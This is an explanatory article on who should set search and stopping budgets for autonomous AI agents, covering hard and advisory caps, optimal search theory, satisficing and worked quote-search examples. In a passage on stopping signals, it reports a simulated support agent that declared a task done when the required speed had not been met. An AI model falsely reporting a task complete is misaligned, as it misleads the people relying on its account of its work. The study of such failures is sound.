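# Who should set search and stopping budgets for autonomous AI agents

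## Agents, principals and the kinds of budget

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search or a code editor, without a person approving each step. Many of the tasks people give agents are searches, such as finding the cause of a fault, the answer to a question or a cheaper supplier. Continuing a search uses computation, money or time, so someone has to decide when to stop. This does not have to be the person who wants the result.

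### How a run goes on, and how it ends

Most agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes each step as a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes some reasoning, chooses an action such as a search, and receives the result. All of this is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The loop ends when the agent solves the problem or reaches a maximum number of steps.

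*How the agent loop works*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates this loop with a small repair job. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for one file. Claude runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the code, then edits it and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth turn, it writes a short closing message without calling a tool, which ends the loop. There is no limit on turns or spending unless the developer sets one.

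The tests give that job a natural end. A request to "improve this codebase", which the guide mentions as an open-ended prompt, has no such end, and neither does a request to find a good price. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller version of the loop, which exits when a checking program confirms the goal, when three steps pass without progress or when the budget runs out. But somebody has to write each of those checks. The loop only repeats, so the standard for "enough" has to come from a person, other software or the model's own judgment.

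The signal to stop mostly comes from the model. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 widely used frameworks (software kits for building agents) and found that 13 stop on a signal that the model generates: a set phrase, a call to a "finish" tool, or a turn without a tool call. Three compute the decision in their own code, and the documentation for the remaining one was unclear. They picked the frameworks by hand, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

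Such signals can come too early or not at all. In one simulated phone-support task that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent declared the job done at a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200 Mbps. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports the opposite problem in an agent that investigated simulated security alerts. The agent's model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose another probe in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when the evidence had put the probability of one explanation above 99.9% and no permitted probe remained. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, old model, and larger models in the same study did reach conclusions, though not always on good evidence.

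If the developer also leaves out a limit, such a run can go on indefinitely. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026, *When Agents Do Not Stop*) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective bound in 47 of them. One loop continued for as long as the model kept requesting web searches. The affected projects are under 1% of the total, but the scan can catch only faults visible in the code.

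### Principals and budgets

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who bears the costs. The term comes from economics, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes it from Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 described agency as a contract in which one party engages another to perform a service and gives it some authority to decide. Costs arise when the two parties differ in interests or information. The principal spends on monitoring, the agent spends on assurances, and a "residual loss" remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones the principal would have made. The loss from ending a search too early or too late is one example.

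Anthropic uses "principals" more broadly than economists do, to include itself, the businesses that build on its models, and end users. In the economic sense, a firm that has Claude collect price quotes is the principal, and Anthropic is a supplier.

A budget is a limit on what an agent may use up, in computation, money, time or actions. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well agents forecast their own resource use, divides budgets into two kinds. The internal budget covers the agent's own computation, mainly tokens, the word fragments that suppliers count to bill for what a model reads and writes. The external budget covers what the agent's actions commit in the world, such as money, time or stock. Heavy use of one budget doesn't require heavy use of the other, since an agent can place a ruinous order with very few tokens, or use millions of tokens without committing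 its principal to anything.

An internal budget is a single running total, but external budgets usually have several dimensions that conflict with each other. In the simulated warehouse that Lin and colleagues built, the agent has limits on cost, weeks and storage space, and holding more stock raises revenue but uses up storage.

Budgets also differ in whether anything enforces them. A hard cap is a limit that something outside the agent enforces, so the run stops there even if the agent would have continued. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap on a session's tokens, web searches and running time. The session pauses at the cap, and the principal can raise it. An advisory budget is a limit the agent knows about and should keep to, but nothing enforces it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that the model sees as it works, and calls it "a soft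 hint, not a hard cap".

The dollar ceiling counts only Anthropic's own charges. It does not count money the agent spends elsewhere, such as on goods from a supplier, so even a tight ceiling may leave that spending unlimited.

### An agent that collects price quotes

Suppose a firm sends an agent to collect price quotes for a part. Each quote would save the firm some amount compared with what it pays now. That saving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, whatever the earlier quotes were, and both the firm and the agent know this. The agent asks one supplier at a time, and there is always another to ask. Every query costs *c*, in the same units as the savings, and the firm pays it. The best quote so far stays open, so the firm can always take it. After *n* queries, with a best saving of *m*, the firm is better off by

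*m* − *cn*.

Suppose each query costs 2 and the first three quotes would save the firm 40, 72 and 55. If the agent stops there, the firm takes the second quote and gains 72 − 6 = 66. Should the agent send a fourth query, which costs another 2 for certain and helps only if its quote saves more than 72?

The example simplifies a good deal. The cost *c* never changes, and it combines internal spending (the tokens it takes to write to a supplier and read the reply) with external spending (a fee, a day's delay). Real costs vary. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which send the whole history of the run back to the model at every round. Most of the bill was for this rereading, which suggests that late steps tend to cost more than early ones.

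A stopping rule determines whether an agent should continue, given what it has found and spent so far. An example is "Stop at the first quote that saves at least 70." The stopping threshold is the value of the best find so far at which the principal wants the search to end. The 70 in the rule is the firm's threshold only if the firm wants the search to end there, and an agent can follow a rule that has the wrong number in it. An intervention is any act by which a principal halts, corrects or redirects a running agent. For example, the firm might tell the agent to try only suppliers that deliver within a week. If the firm sees the 72 and tells the agent that this is good enough, the intervention is a halt.

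### Why a cap is not a stopping rule

In *Budgets*, a worked example for Anthropic's developers, Avilla (2026) had an agent write a survey of the market for software-monitoring tools. The instructions included a vague stopping rule, which was to keep researching until confident that the survey was complete. Avilla first set a hard cap of $0.10. The agent made 11 tool calls, nearly all of them web searches, and the session paused with nothing written. It had spent $0.12, because the request that crosses the cap still finishes. Avilla then raised the cap to $5. The agent resumed, judged its research complete, wrote the survey and stopped at $1.83, before reaching the cap.

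The quote example gives probabilities for the same two outcomes. With a threshold of 70 and a hard cap of three queries, the chance that all three quotes fall short is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and the cap then ends the search before the firm has a quote it wants. The chance that the first quote is good enough is 30%, and the same cap then allows two more queries that the firm does not want. Wang and colleagues call a hard limit a "backstop, not evidence of task completion".

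An agent can also keep going until it reaches its cap even though it already has enough information to answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions to answer, a limit of eight actions, and a search tool that the researchers could make fail. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. It answered only one of these questions at that point when left alone, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer then.

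Telling agents about the limit did not lead them to stop sensibly. The smaller models then mostly answered on the last permitted action, and when the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to sixteen, these models waited until the sixteenth. On failing sources, this roughly doubled their searches with no benefit. Of the seven agents in the study, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without prompting.

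### Who could set the budget

The principal is the obvious candidate to set the budget, because the principal pays and knows what a result is worth and when it must arrive, but usually cannot observe the run. Bai and colleagues note that users learn the cost only when the task is over, and owe it even if the task fails. Past bills are a weak guide, since two runs at the same task could differ by as much as 30 times in tokens (though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest). A large bill did not necessarily mean careful work either, since accuracy often peaked at intermediate cost. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) includes this limitation in a formal model, where the principal sees the quality of the output but not how many tokens were used or which LLM produced them.

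The agent sees every quote and dead end in its search, which the principal does not, and it sometimes sees a count of its spending. It does not know what a saving is worth to the firm unless someone tells it. In the *Contracting* model, the agent pays for its tokens and receives a share of the value, but that describes a business that sells an agent's work better than it describes the software. The software pays nothing, so any tendency to search for too long or too briefly comes from its training and instructions.

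A third candidate is the company that supplies the model. It knows what computation costs and can see how much similar tasks use across many customers, but it can't see what one firm would gain from a cheaper part. It also earns more from longer runs where customers pay by the token. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two suppliers. The better one can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and adds a 25% margin either way. If the user values each percentage point at $0.02, the user gains about $1.09 from the cheaper answer and $0.55 from the more accurate one. Yet the supplier makes four times as much profit on the more accurate answer, and it keeps the customer because its rival offers even less value.

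This shows that suppliers have an incentive to pad their runs, but it is not evidence that any of them do. The incentive also depends on pricing, since a supplier charging a flat monthly fee would presumably prefer short runs. Suppliers also sell ways to limit spending, such as Anthropic's caps.

The last candidate is a separate controller, a program outside the model that watches the run and can end it. Liu and Wang built one for security alerts, using tables of what each probe returned in past cases with known causes. After each new result, the controller updates the probability of every explanation. It closes the case once one explanation reaches 80% and a current observation supports it. With this controller, the model that had never finished a case completed 92% of them. Zhang and colleagues had similar success with a simpler controller that forced an answer after five useless results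 in a row.

A controller bears no costs and relies on whatever its makers put in. Liu and Wang acknowledge that their controller can reach a wrong verdict if the tables are inaccurate or the true cause is missing from the list. A controller that ends the quote search at 70 serves the firm only if 70 is the right number, and somebody had to choose that number. A controller can therefore carry out a stopping decision more reliably than a model does, but the decision still belongs to whoever wrote the rule.

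The subject divides into two questions. The first is who is best placed to decide when a search ends, given that the principal knows what a result is worth and pays for it, while the agent sees what the search has found. The second is what anyone else can learn about the principal's wishes. If a firm halts its agent at a saving of 72, an observer can infer something about the firm's threshold, but how much depends on when the firm was checking on the search and what it knew that the agent did not.

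## Optimal search: the point at which looking further stops paying

In the quote example, the agent has spent 6 on three queries, and its best quote saves the firm 72. A fourth query costs 2 and has a 28% chance of finding a better quote, which would save 14 more on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.28 × 14 = 3.92. That is more than 2, so the agent should ask again.

Optimal search theory turns this comparison into a general rule. It assumes the searcher knows what resources each look requires and how likely each result is, which is often a lot to assume.

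### From a fixed number of quotes to a threshold

The theory began when Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, asked how many sellers a buyer should get prices from. Each extra seller lowers the best price the buyer can expect, but by less than the one before. The buyer should keep adding sellers until the expected saving from one more just covers the cost of asking. For prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, Stigler showed that the lowest of *n* prices averages 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the best of *n* quotes in the example saves 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. At 2 per query, the best number is six quotes, which save 85.7 on average and cost 12, for a net saving of 73.7.

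Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many quotes to get, which *Equilibrium Price Dispersion* (Burdett and Judd, 1983) calls "nonsequential search". Even if the first quote saves 95, the agent still pays for five more that will almost certainly be worse.

An agent that reads each quote before asking for the next can avoid this. In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) worked out the rule for an unemployed worker who gets one wage offer per period, at a fixed cost, and knows how offers are distributed. The worker should take the first offer that reaches a critical value.

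Call that value *r*, and let *X* be the saving on the next quote. If the agent already has a quote worth *r*, the next one helps only when *X* is larger, and then by *X* − *r*. The reservation value is the *r* at which the expected gain equals the cost of the query:

E[max(*X* − *r*, 0)] = *c*.

The left side shrinks as *r* rises, so each cost has only one reservation value.

The equation covers only the next query, but that is enough to decide whether to stop. If the best quote so far is below *r*, one more query is expected to gain more than it costs, so stopping would be a mistake. Above *r*, another query would lose money on average, and so would any later one, because the best quote can only stay the same or improve.

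### The quote example solved

If the best saving so far is *r*, the next quote beats it with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − *r*)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product, (100 − *r*)²/200. Setting this equal to 2 gives (100 − *r*)² = 400, so *r* = 80. The table gives the solution for three costs.

| Cost per query | Reservation value | Chance that a quote reaches it | Expected queries | Average saving accepted | Expected spending | Expected net payoff |
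|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 10 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 40% | 2.5 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

As in McCall's model, the expected number of queries is one divided by the chance that a quote meets the threshold. When queries are cheaper, the firm makes more of them, though in this example it still spends less in total. If each query costs 2, the firm earns 80 on average with the threshold, compared with 73.7 if it decides in advance to get six quotes. It also makes one fewer query on average with the threshold.

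The net payoff equals the reservation value *r* in every row, and this holds for other distributions too. Let *p* be the chance that a quote reaches *r*. The expected gain from one query is *p* times the average amount by which acceptable quotes exceed *r*, and at the reservation value this gain equals the cost of a query, *c*. The average excess is therefore *c*/*p*, which is also the expected cost of the whole search. On average, the firm accepts a quote of *r* plus *c*/*p* and spends *c*/*p* on the search, so its net payoff is *r*.

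McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, reach the same result by considering what happens when a searcher turns down an offer. The searcher is then back where the search began, so the threshold for accepting an offer is the value of starting again.

The firm can also use the reservation value to decide whether to start searching at all. If a query cost more than 50, the reservation value would be negative, and the firm would do better to keep its present supplier. McCall used the same reasoning to explain why some "discouraged workers" stop looking for jobs.

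The money already spent does not affect the decision. With a best saving of 72 after three queries, stopping leaves the firm with 72 − 6, and continuing until a quote reaches 80 leaves it with 80 − 6 on average. If the agent had spent 60 instead, both figures would be 54 lower and continuing would still be better by 8. A run of low savings also does not reduce the number of further queries the agent should expect to need. About 11% of searches reach ten queries without a saving of 80, and the agent should still expect to need five more.

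The threshold of 70 used in the earlier examples would be right if each query cost 4.5. At a cost of 2 it is too low, but the firm loses little, since it still nets 78.3 on average. Setting the threshold too high loses more than setting it too low by the same amount. The right threshold here is 80, and a threshold of 65 nets 76.8, while one of 95 nets only 57.5. Because the right threshold depends on the searcher's costs, an agent whose costs differ from its principal's would stop at a different point.

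### Options that differ

So far every supplier has looked the same in advance. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) considers options that differ. A searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and known distribution of rewards. She learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best reward.

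Weitzman proved that Pandora can choose her best next move without considering every combination of results so far. Each box gets its own reservation value from the equation above, using only that box's cost and distribution. Pandora opens the closed box with the highest reservation value, and she stops when her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. If all the boxes are alike, this is the same as using McCall's threshold.

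Weitzman's example is a research department that is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The version here is from Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, who leave out interest and delays. Process alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Process omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. If the department could develop only one, alpha would be worth 62.5 and omega 28. But the reservation values are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega:

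0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15

0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20

The department should therefore develop omega first and turn to alpha only if omega fails. This plan is worth 78. Starting with alpha is worth 75, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's reservation value, so the department would always go on to develop omega too. The difference of 3 arises because developing omega first gives the department a 20% chance of not having to spend 15 on alpha.

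This rule favors long shots because Pandora can fall back on another box if the result is bad, so she loses only the search cost, however bad the result is. A wider spread of outcomes with the same average therefore raises the reservation value. If savings in the quote example ran only from 25 to 75, the average would still be 50, but the reservation value at a search cost of 2 would drop from 80 to about 61.

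### Looking for something that may not be there

In some searches, each box either contains a reward *R*, with probability *p*, or is empty. The reservation value of such a box is *R* − *c*/*p*. When the searcher is looking for the same object in every box, *R* is the same for all of them, and the searcher should next open the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Suppose reading a log costs 2 and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault, while running a full set of tests costs 10 and has a 30% chance. The chance per unit of cost is 5% for the log and 3% for the tests, so the agent should start with the log.

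Weitzman notes that this was already the known rule for finding a hidden object, and cites Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975). That work goes back to Bernard Koopman, who studied submarine search for the US Navy during the Second World War. A navy may search an area that has no submarine in it, just as an agent may look for a bug in code that has none.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bug exists, and each look has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. Finding it is worth 100 and a look costs 5. The first look succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, so its expected gain is 10. If it fails, the agent should think a bug less likely than before. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bug exists after *k* failed looks is

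0.5 × 0.8^*k* / (0.5 × 0.8^*k* + 0.5).

The numerator is the chance that there is a bug and every look has missed it. The denominator adds 0.5, the chance that there was never a bug.

| Failed looks so far | Probability that a bug exists | Expected gain from the next look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.00 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 8.89 |
| 2 | 39.0% | 7.80 |
| 3 | 33.9% | 6.77 |
| 4 | 29.1% | 5.81 |
| 5 | 24.7% | 4.94 |

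After five failed looks, the expected gain from another is less than its cost, so the agent should stop. Another failure would make a bug even less likely, so later looks would not be worth their cost either. In this kind of search the agent stops because of bad news, whereas in the quote example it stops because of good news. The failures matter as evidence, but the 25 spent on them is still irrelevant to the decision.

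The agent stops while there is still almost a one-in-four chance that a bug exists. If there is one, the agent misses it in five looks about a third of the time. It stops anyway because, at these costs and values, a more thorough search would lose money on average.

The stopping point depends heavily on the starting probability. If the agent were certain that a bug existed, every look would have an expected gain of 20, and it would never have a reason to stop. An instruction to "find the bug", when there may be none, could therefore lead to a much longer search than an instruction to check for bugs. The table also assumes that each look has an independent chance of success. An agent that keeps running the same test, with the same blind spot, should stop sooner.

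### What moves the threshold

In the quote example, the threshold stays at 80 because nothing changes between queries. McMillan and Rothschild point out that the threshold changes when the searcher's situation does. For example, if the cost of a query rises from 2 to 8, the threshold falls from 80 to 60, and a saving of 72 that the agent passed over earlier is now good enough. This could easily happen to a language-model agent if its later steps cost more, as Bai and colleagues' results suggest they do. Such an agent has to keep its old quotes because it may need to go back to one.

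A deadline does not change the agent's threshold as long as earlier quotes stay open. If the agent can send at most three queries, the threshold is still 80, because one more query raises the expected saving by at least 2 whenever the best saving so far is 80 or less. The limit does cut some searches short, which lowers the expected net payoff from 80 to about 69.8.

Quotes that expire immediately do not by themselves change the threshold, because an agent with a constant threshold never has reason to return to a quote it has rejected.

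A deadline and the loss of earlier quotes together do change the threshold. With one query left, the agent can expect 50 − 2 = 48 from going on, so it should accept any saving above 48. Going on is worth 59.5 with two queries left and 65.7 with three. The threshold therefore starts below 80 and falls as the deadline approaches. A search limited to three queries is worth about 4 less than it would be if earlier quotes stayed open.

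When the options differ, a limit on search can also change the order in which they should be tried. In Weitzman's example, a research department should start with the omega process if it can develop both processes, but with alpha if it has time for only one. A principal who sets a tight cap may therefore need to change which options the agent tries first, as well as how long it searches.

Another assumption is that one find doesn't help predict the next. Urgun and Yariv (2022), in *Retrospective Search*, studied searches along a path where neighbouring finds resemble each other, as when a mining company follows a vein or a clinical trial raises a dose in small steps. In their model, the value changes at random from one point to the next, and the searcher can always go back to the best point so far. The best rule is to stop once the current find falls a fixed distance below the best so far.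 If that distance were 20 and the best find were 72, the searcher would continue at 60 but stop at 52. The rule works because after a poor find, the next few will probably be poor too, and a new record is a long way off.

Other patterns of correlation may have no such simple rule. Weitzman suggests that it would often make sense to open a box early if its contents reveal a lot about the other boxes. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that when boxes can be correlated in any way, the number of past examples needed to learn a near-optimal rule can grow exponentially with the number of boxes.

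The assumption that the searcher knows the distribution also matters. McCall showed that workers who overestimate the wages on offer search for too long. If the agent overestimates the savings from each quote by 10, it sets its threshold at 90 and expects to need five queries, but it needs ten on average, and the firm nets 75. If it overestimates them by 20, it sets its threshold at 100 and never stops. If it underestimates them by 20, it sets its threshold at 60, and the firm still nets 75.

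A sensible agent would notice that the quotes were worse than it expected. Stigler left this problem to others, and Rothschild (1974) took it up in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*. Rothschild's shopper starts with beliefs about how common each price is and updates them after every quote. Shoppers who keep finding high prices usually become discouraged and more willing to pay them. After some number of shops, the shopper will take any price.

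The best rule may not even be a threshold. Suppose the firm knows it is in one of two markets. In one, every supplier would save it 50. In the other, half would save it 60 and the rest 100. If the first quote would save 50, no other supplier would save more, so the agent should accept it. If the first quote would save 60, the next one has an even chance of saving 100, so the agent should reject it and continue. Rothschild gives conditions that rule out such cases, though they restrict what the shopper can believe at the start.

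### Stopping rules for machines

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts this theory to Bayesian optimisation, a standard automated method of tuning things that are expensive to test, such as the training settings of a machine-learning model. A statistical model predicts how well each untried setting would do and how uncertain that prediction is. The software uses these predictions to choose the next trial, then updates them with the result. Similar settings give similar results, so this is a search with correlated finds.

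After every trial, Xie and colleagues' rule compares each untried setting's expected improvement on the best result so far with the cost of trying it, and stops the search when no setting is worth its cost. This is Weitzman's rule with the reservation values recalculated after each trial. Because the settings' results are correlated, the rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Xie and colleagues prove only that, on average, the shortfall in quality plus the money spent is no worse than if the search had stopped after its first trial.

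Xie and colleagues tested their rule against six existing stopping rules on 35 datasets, with 2,000 possible settings for each. They scored each search on its shortfall from the best possible accuracy plus a penalty for computing time. With the smallest penalty and the better-suited of two methods for choosing trials, their rule was among the top three combinations of stopping rule and method on 74% of the datasets, and on 90% of those with more than 10,000 examples. It did less well on small datasets and on two of three further tasks, probably because the statistical model was a poor fit. Early predictions were so unstable that they did not let any rule stop a search during its first 20 trials.

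The rule needs a value for time, measured in accuracy. Someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain one percentage point values each second at 0.00001 of accuracy. Xie and colleagues leave this rate to whoever sets the problem, because the software cannot work it out from the trials.

In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how many tools a language-model agent should have for a task. Every extra tool gives the model more to read and another way to make a mistake. Before the agent starts, their program takes a list of tools ranked by apparent relevance and decides how far down the list to go. A selection scores 1 if it includes every tool the task requires and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for each tool included.

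Looking one step ahead fails here because tools can depend on each other. Suppose a task requires two tools, and each tool added lowers the score by 0.12. The first adds nothing on its own, so a one-step rule would stop with no tools and a score of 0, although both tools together would score 0.76. Quotes don't depend on each other in this way, because the firm keeps only the best one. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their program to compare stopping now with the best later stopping point, using past tasks for which they knew the required tools.

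On 67 retail customer-service tasks with seven available tools, the best fixed number of tools was five, which scored 0.300 on average. The program chose a number for each task, averaging 4.34, and scored 0.400. Choosing with perfect knowledge of the required tools would have scored 0.513. In live runs, agents given the program's selection completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% for agents given all seven tools. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the program's selections averaged 4.4 tools, 37% fewer than the full set.

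The program chooses before any tool has returned a result, so it is more like Stigler's buyer than McCall's worker. Feng and colleagues tested their approach on 1,343 tasks in five areas, and it did not always do best. On 28 airline tasks, a simple cut-off based on relevance per unit of cost had a slightly higher average than the program. On the retail tasks, when tools were most expensive, giving every task the same small number of tools worked about as well as the program, and sometimes better.

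## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

The agent can work out the threshold of 80 in the quote example only if it knows what a query costs and how likely each saving is. The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people often know such things. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955), he described a simpler way of choosing, which he called "satisficing" a year later.

A satisficer has an aspiration level, the result it counts as good enough. It looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one by one, and the seller takes the first of at least $15,000, without estimating the chance of a better one.

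Simon suggests, as a "vague principle", that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the level helps end the search because more options then count as satisfactory. A more persistent searcher might instead keep the same level and look in more places.

Satisficing can save much effort. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for a clearly good line of play, he cut this to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.

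### What "good enough" can mean

A firm that tells its agent to stop at a saving of 80 may have calculated that number, may have guessed because it could not do the calculation, or may want to save no more than that.

Simon's appendix covers the case where the aspiration level is calculated. If the seller knows the odds of every future offer, the best acceptance price works like a reservation value, although it can change from day to day. In the quote example, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 sends the same queries and accepts the same quotes as an optimal searcher.

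The two differ once the level starts to adjust. Suppose the level starts at 80, and each time the agent's best quote falls short, the agent lowers the level by 5 and asks another supplier. If savings really do range from 0 to 100, a low quote is only bad luck, and lowering the level reduces the firm's average net savings from 80 to about 76. But suppose that, unknown to the agent, no supplier can save the firm more than 60. With a fixed threshold of 80, the agent never stops. With the falling level, it stops after about seven queries on average and the firm nets about 40, most of the 44.5 it would have netted if the agent had known the market.

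Simon thought this kind of ignorance was normal, since a person "does not in general know these costs". Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reached a similar view in *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know the options and the odds. It can do better when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or when the calculation is too large to finish.

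Satisficing also makes it easier to handle several goals at once. A firm can ask for a saving of at least 70 and delivery within a week without deciding how much money a day's delay is worth. To calculate a reservation value, it would have to measure both in the same unit.

The remaining possibility is that the firm wants no more than it asked for. Simon represents this with a payoff of 1 for any satisfactory result and 0 for any other. He expected the objection that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that the seller may have to accept or refuse one offer before the next arrives. Another was that a two-valued payoff can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the last.

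A firm with such a payoff wants the agent to stop at the same saving whatever a query costs, as long as searching is worthwhile. Suppose a saving of 70 lets the firm keep a product worth 50 to it, and any further saving is worth nothing. Each query has a 30% chance of reaching 70, so a query is worth 15 on average. The firm wants the agent to continue until it reaches 70 whether a query costs 2 or 8. If a query costs more than 15, the firm doesn't want a search at all. The calculated threshold, by contrast, drops from 80 to 60 when the cost rises from 2 to 8.

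A searcher whose threshold falls during a search may still be optimising. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) models a person who gathers noisy evidence about which of two items is better. If the evidence is still inconclusive after a long time, the items are probably about equally good, so the choice matters little and the person should settle for weaker and weaker evidence. The paper also proves that if the cost of time can vary freely, any pattern of stopping is optimal for some set of costs. Saying that satisficing is optimal "once all the costs are counted" therefore means little unless someone can specify them.

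### How people set their thresholds

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested Simon's account on students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. In the main experiment, 76 students chose from 10, 20 or 40 options and had up to two minutes. They could change their selection at any time, and they earned the amount they had selected at a random moment. This gave them a reason to keep the best option they had found selected, which let the researchers follow the search as it happened.

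Sixty-eight of the students switched between options as if they were searching through them one at a time, and nearly every switch was to a more valuable option. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these students stopped looking.

| Number of options | Estimated threshold, three operations per option | Estimated threshold, seven operations per option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
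| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short, and 78% when they were long. Random stopping would have scored 50%.

The students' thresholds only partly matched the optimal ones. Longer sums made each option harder to evaluate, so the threshold should have fallen, and it did. But the students' thresholds also rose with the number of options, which doesn't affect the threshold in the researchers' model of optimal search. The optimal threshold also falls over the two minutes, because a late find is less likely to count, but the researchers found no sign of this in the data. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where it is worth exploring a larger range to learn what is available. Because the researchers pooled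 the students' decisions, we can learn little from their estimates about how much thresholds vary between people.

Shoppers outside the laboratory may not use thresholds at all. In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing Behavior*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2012) found that the prices online shoppers had already seen did not affect whether they kept looking. The data better fitted a model in which shoppers decide in advance how many sellers to visit, as Stigler's buyer does.

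Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, asked people directly for their aspiration levels. Each of 48 people faced 100 problems with hidden payoffs between 1 and 100, generated so that nobody could assign probabilities to them. For a small fee, a person could name a level and learn whether any payoff reached it. A larger fee revealed the highest payoff, and people who paid nothing received the lowest.

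The researchers compared these choices with a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people try to keep their largest possible regret small. Under this theory, a satisficer should set each level halfway between the highest and lowest values still possible. People's levels were close to this but slightly higher. Their choice of strategy matched the theory much less well. Only 56% of their choices between satisficing, paying for the best and paying nothing agreed with it, and they paid nothing in half of the problems, compared with the 17.5% the theory recommends. However, they earned more on average than they would have by following the theory, so they may have had a different aim.

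In *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task* (Bugbee and Gonzalez, 2025), 143 people opened boxes in sequences of ten. They could not go back to an earlier box, and they earned a bonus only if they picked the box with the highest value. Some only had to choose a box, while others also had to state, before each box, the lowest value they would accept. The software enforced that minimum for half of the second group.

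People who stated no threshold picked the best box 46% of the time, compared with 38% for those whose thresholds were enforced and 34% for those who could ignore theirs. The last group followed their thresholds for only about a fifth of the boxes, and chose correctly more often when they ignored them. Everyone's choices improved with practice, but the stated thresholds got no closer to the optimum. Only the best box paid, so the experiment did not test stopping at good enough. Even so, a firm that writes "stop at 70" into an agent's instructions may be setting a threshold that it would not follow itself.

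### Deciding how long to decide

A searcher that tries to calculate its stopping point runs into a regress:

1. Each further look has a cost, so the searcher should weigh the likely gain against it.
2. This weighing uses time or computation, so it has a cost too.
3. The searcher should therefore also weigh whether to do the weighing, and for how long.
4. That judgment has a cost as well, and so does every judgment about a judgment.
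5. No searcher can make infinitely many judgments.

So at some level, the searcher has to act on a limit that it did not work out.

The cost of deciding whether to keep searching can matter in practice. If the agent's best quote saves 72, continuing is worth 8 more on average than stopping. An agent that spends more than 8 on making that decision loses money whichever option it chooses. At a best saving of 79, the difference is only 1, so a close call deserves less thought. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies this trade-off. Whatever a system spends on metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, is no longer available for solving the problem itself.

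The fourth step is correct but often harmless. Comparing a quote with 80 takes almost no effort, and a firm that calculates the 80 once can use it in a thousand searches. Somebody still had to decide, without a calculation, how carefully to calculate it, but a poor decision would do little harm per search.

Some economists saw the regress as a problem for their own models, which assumed that people with limited reasoning choose the best way to decide. That seems to give those people unlimited reasoning one level up. *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (Lipman, 1991) answers this by continuing the regress through infinitely many levels. The result is a model of all the options as the person perceives them, including every way of refining those perceptions. In that model, the person surely chooses the option that seems best, so the assumption is consistent. This defends the economists'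 models but doesn't help an agent with a limited supply of tokens, which cannot work through infinitely many levels.

### The value of another computation

Researchers in artificial intelligence have mostly dealt with the regress by cutting it short. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with a cost. Its value is

E[value of the best action after computing] − value of the best action now − cost of computing.

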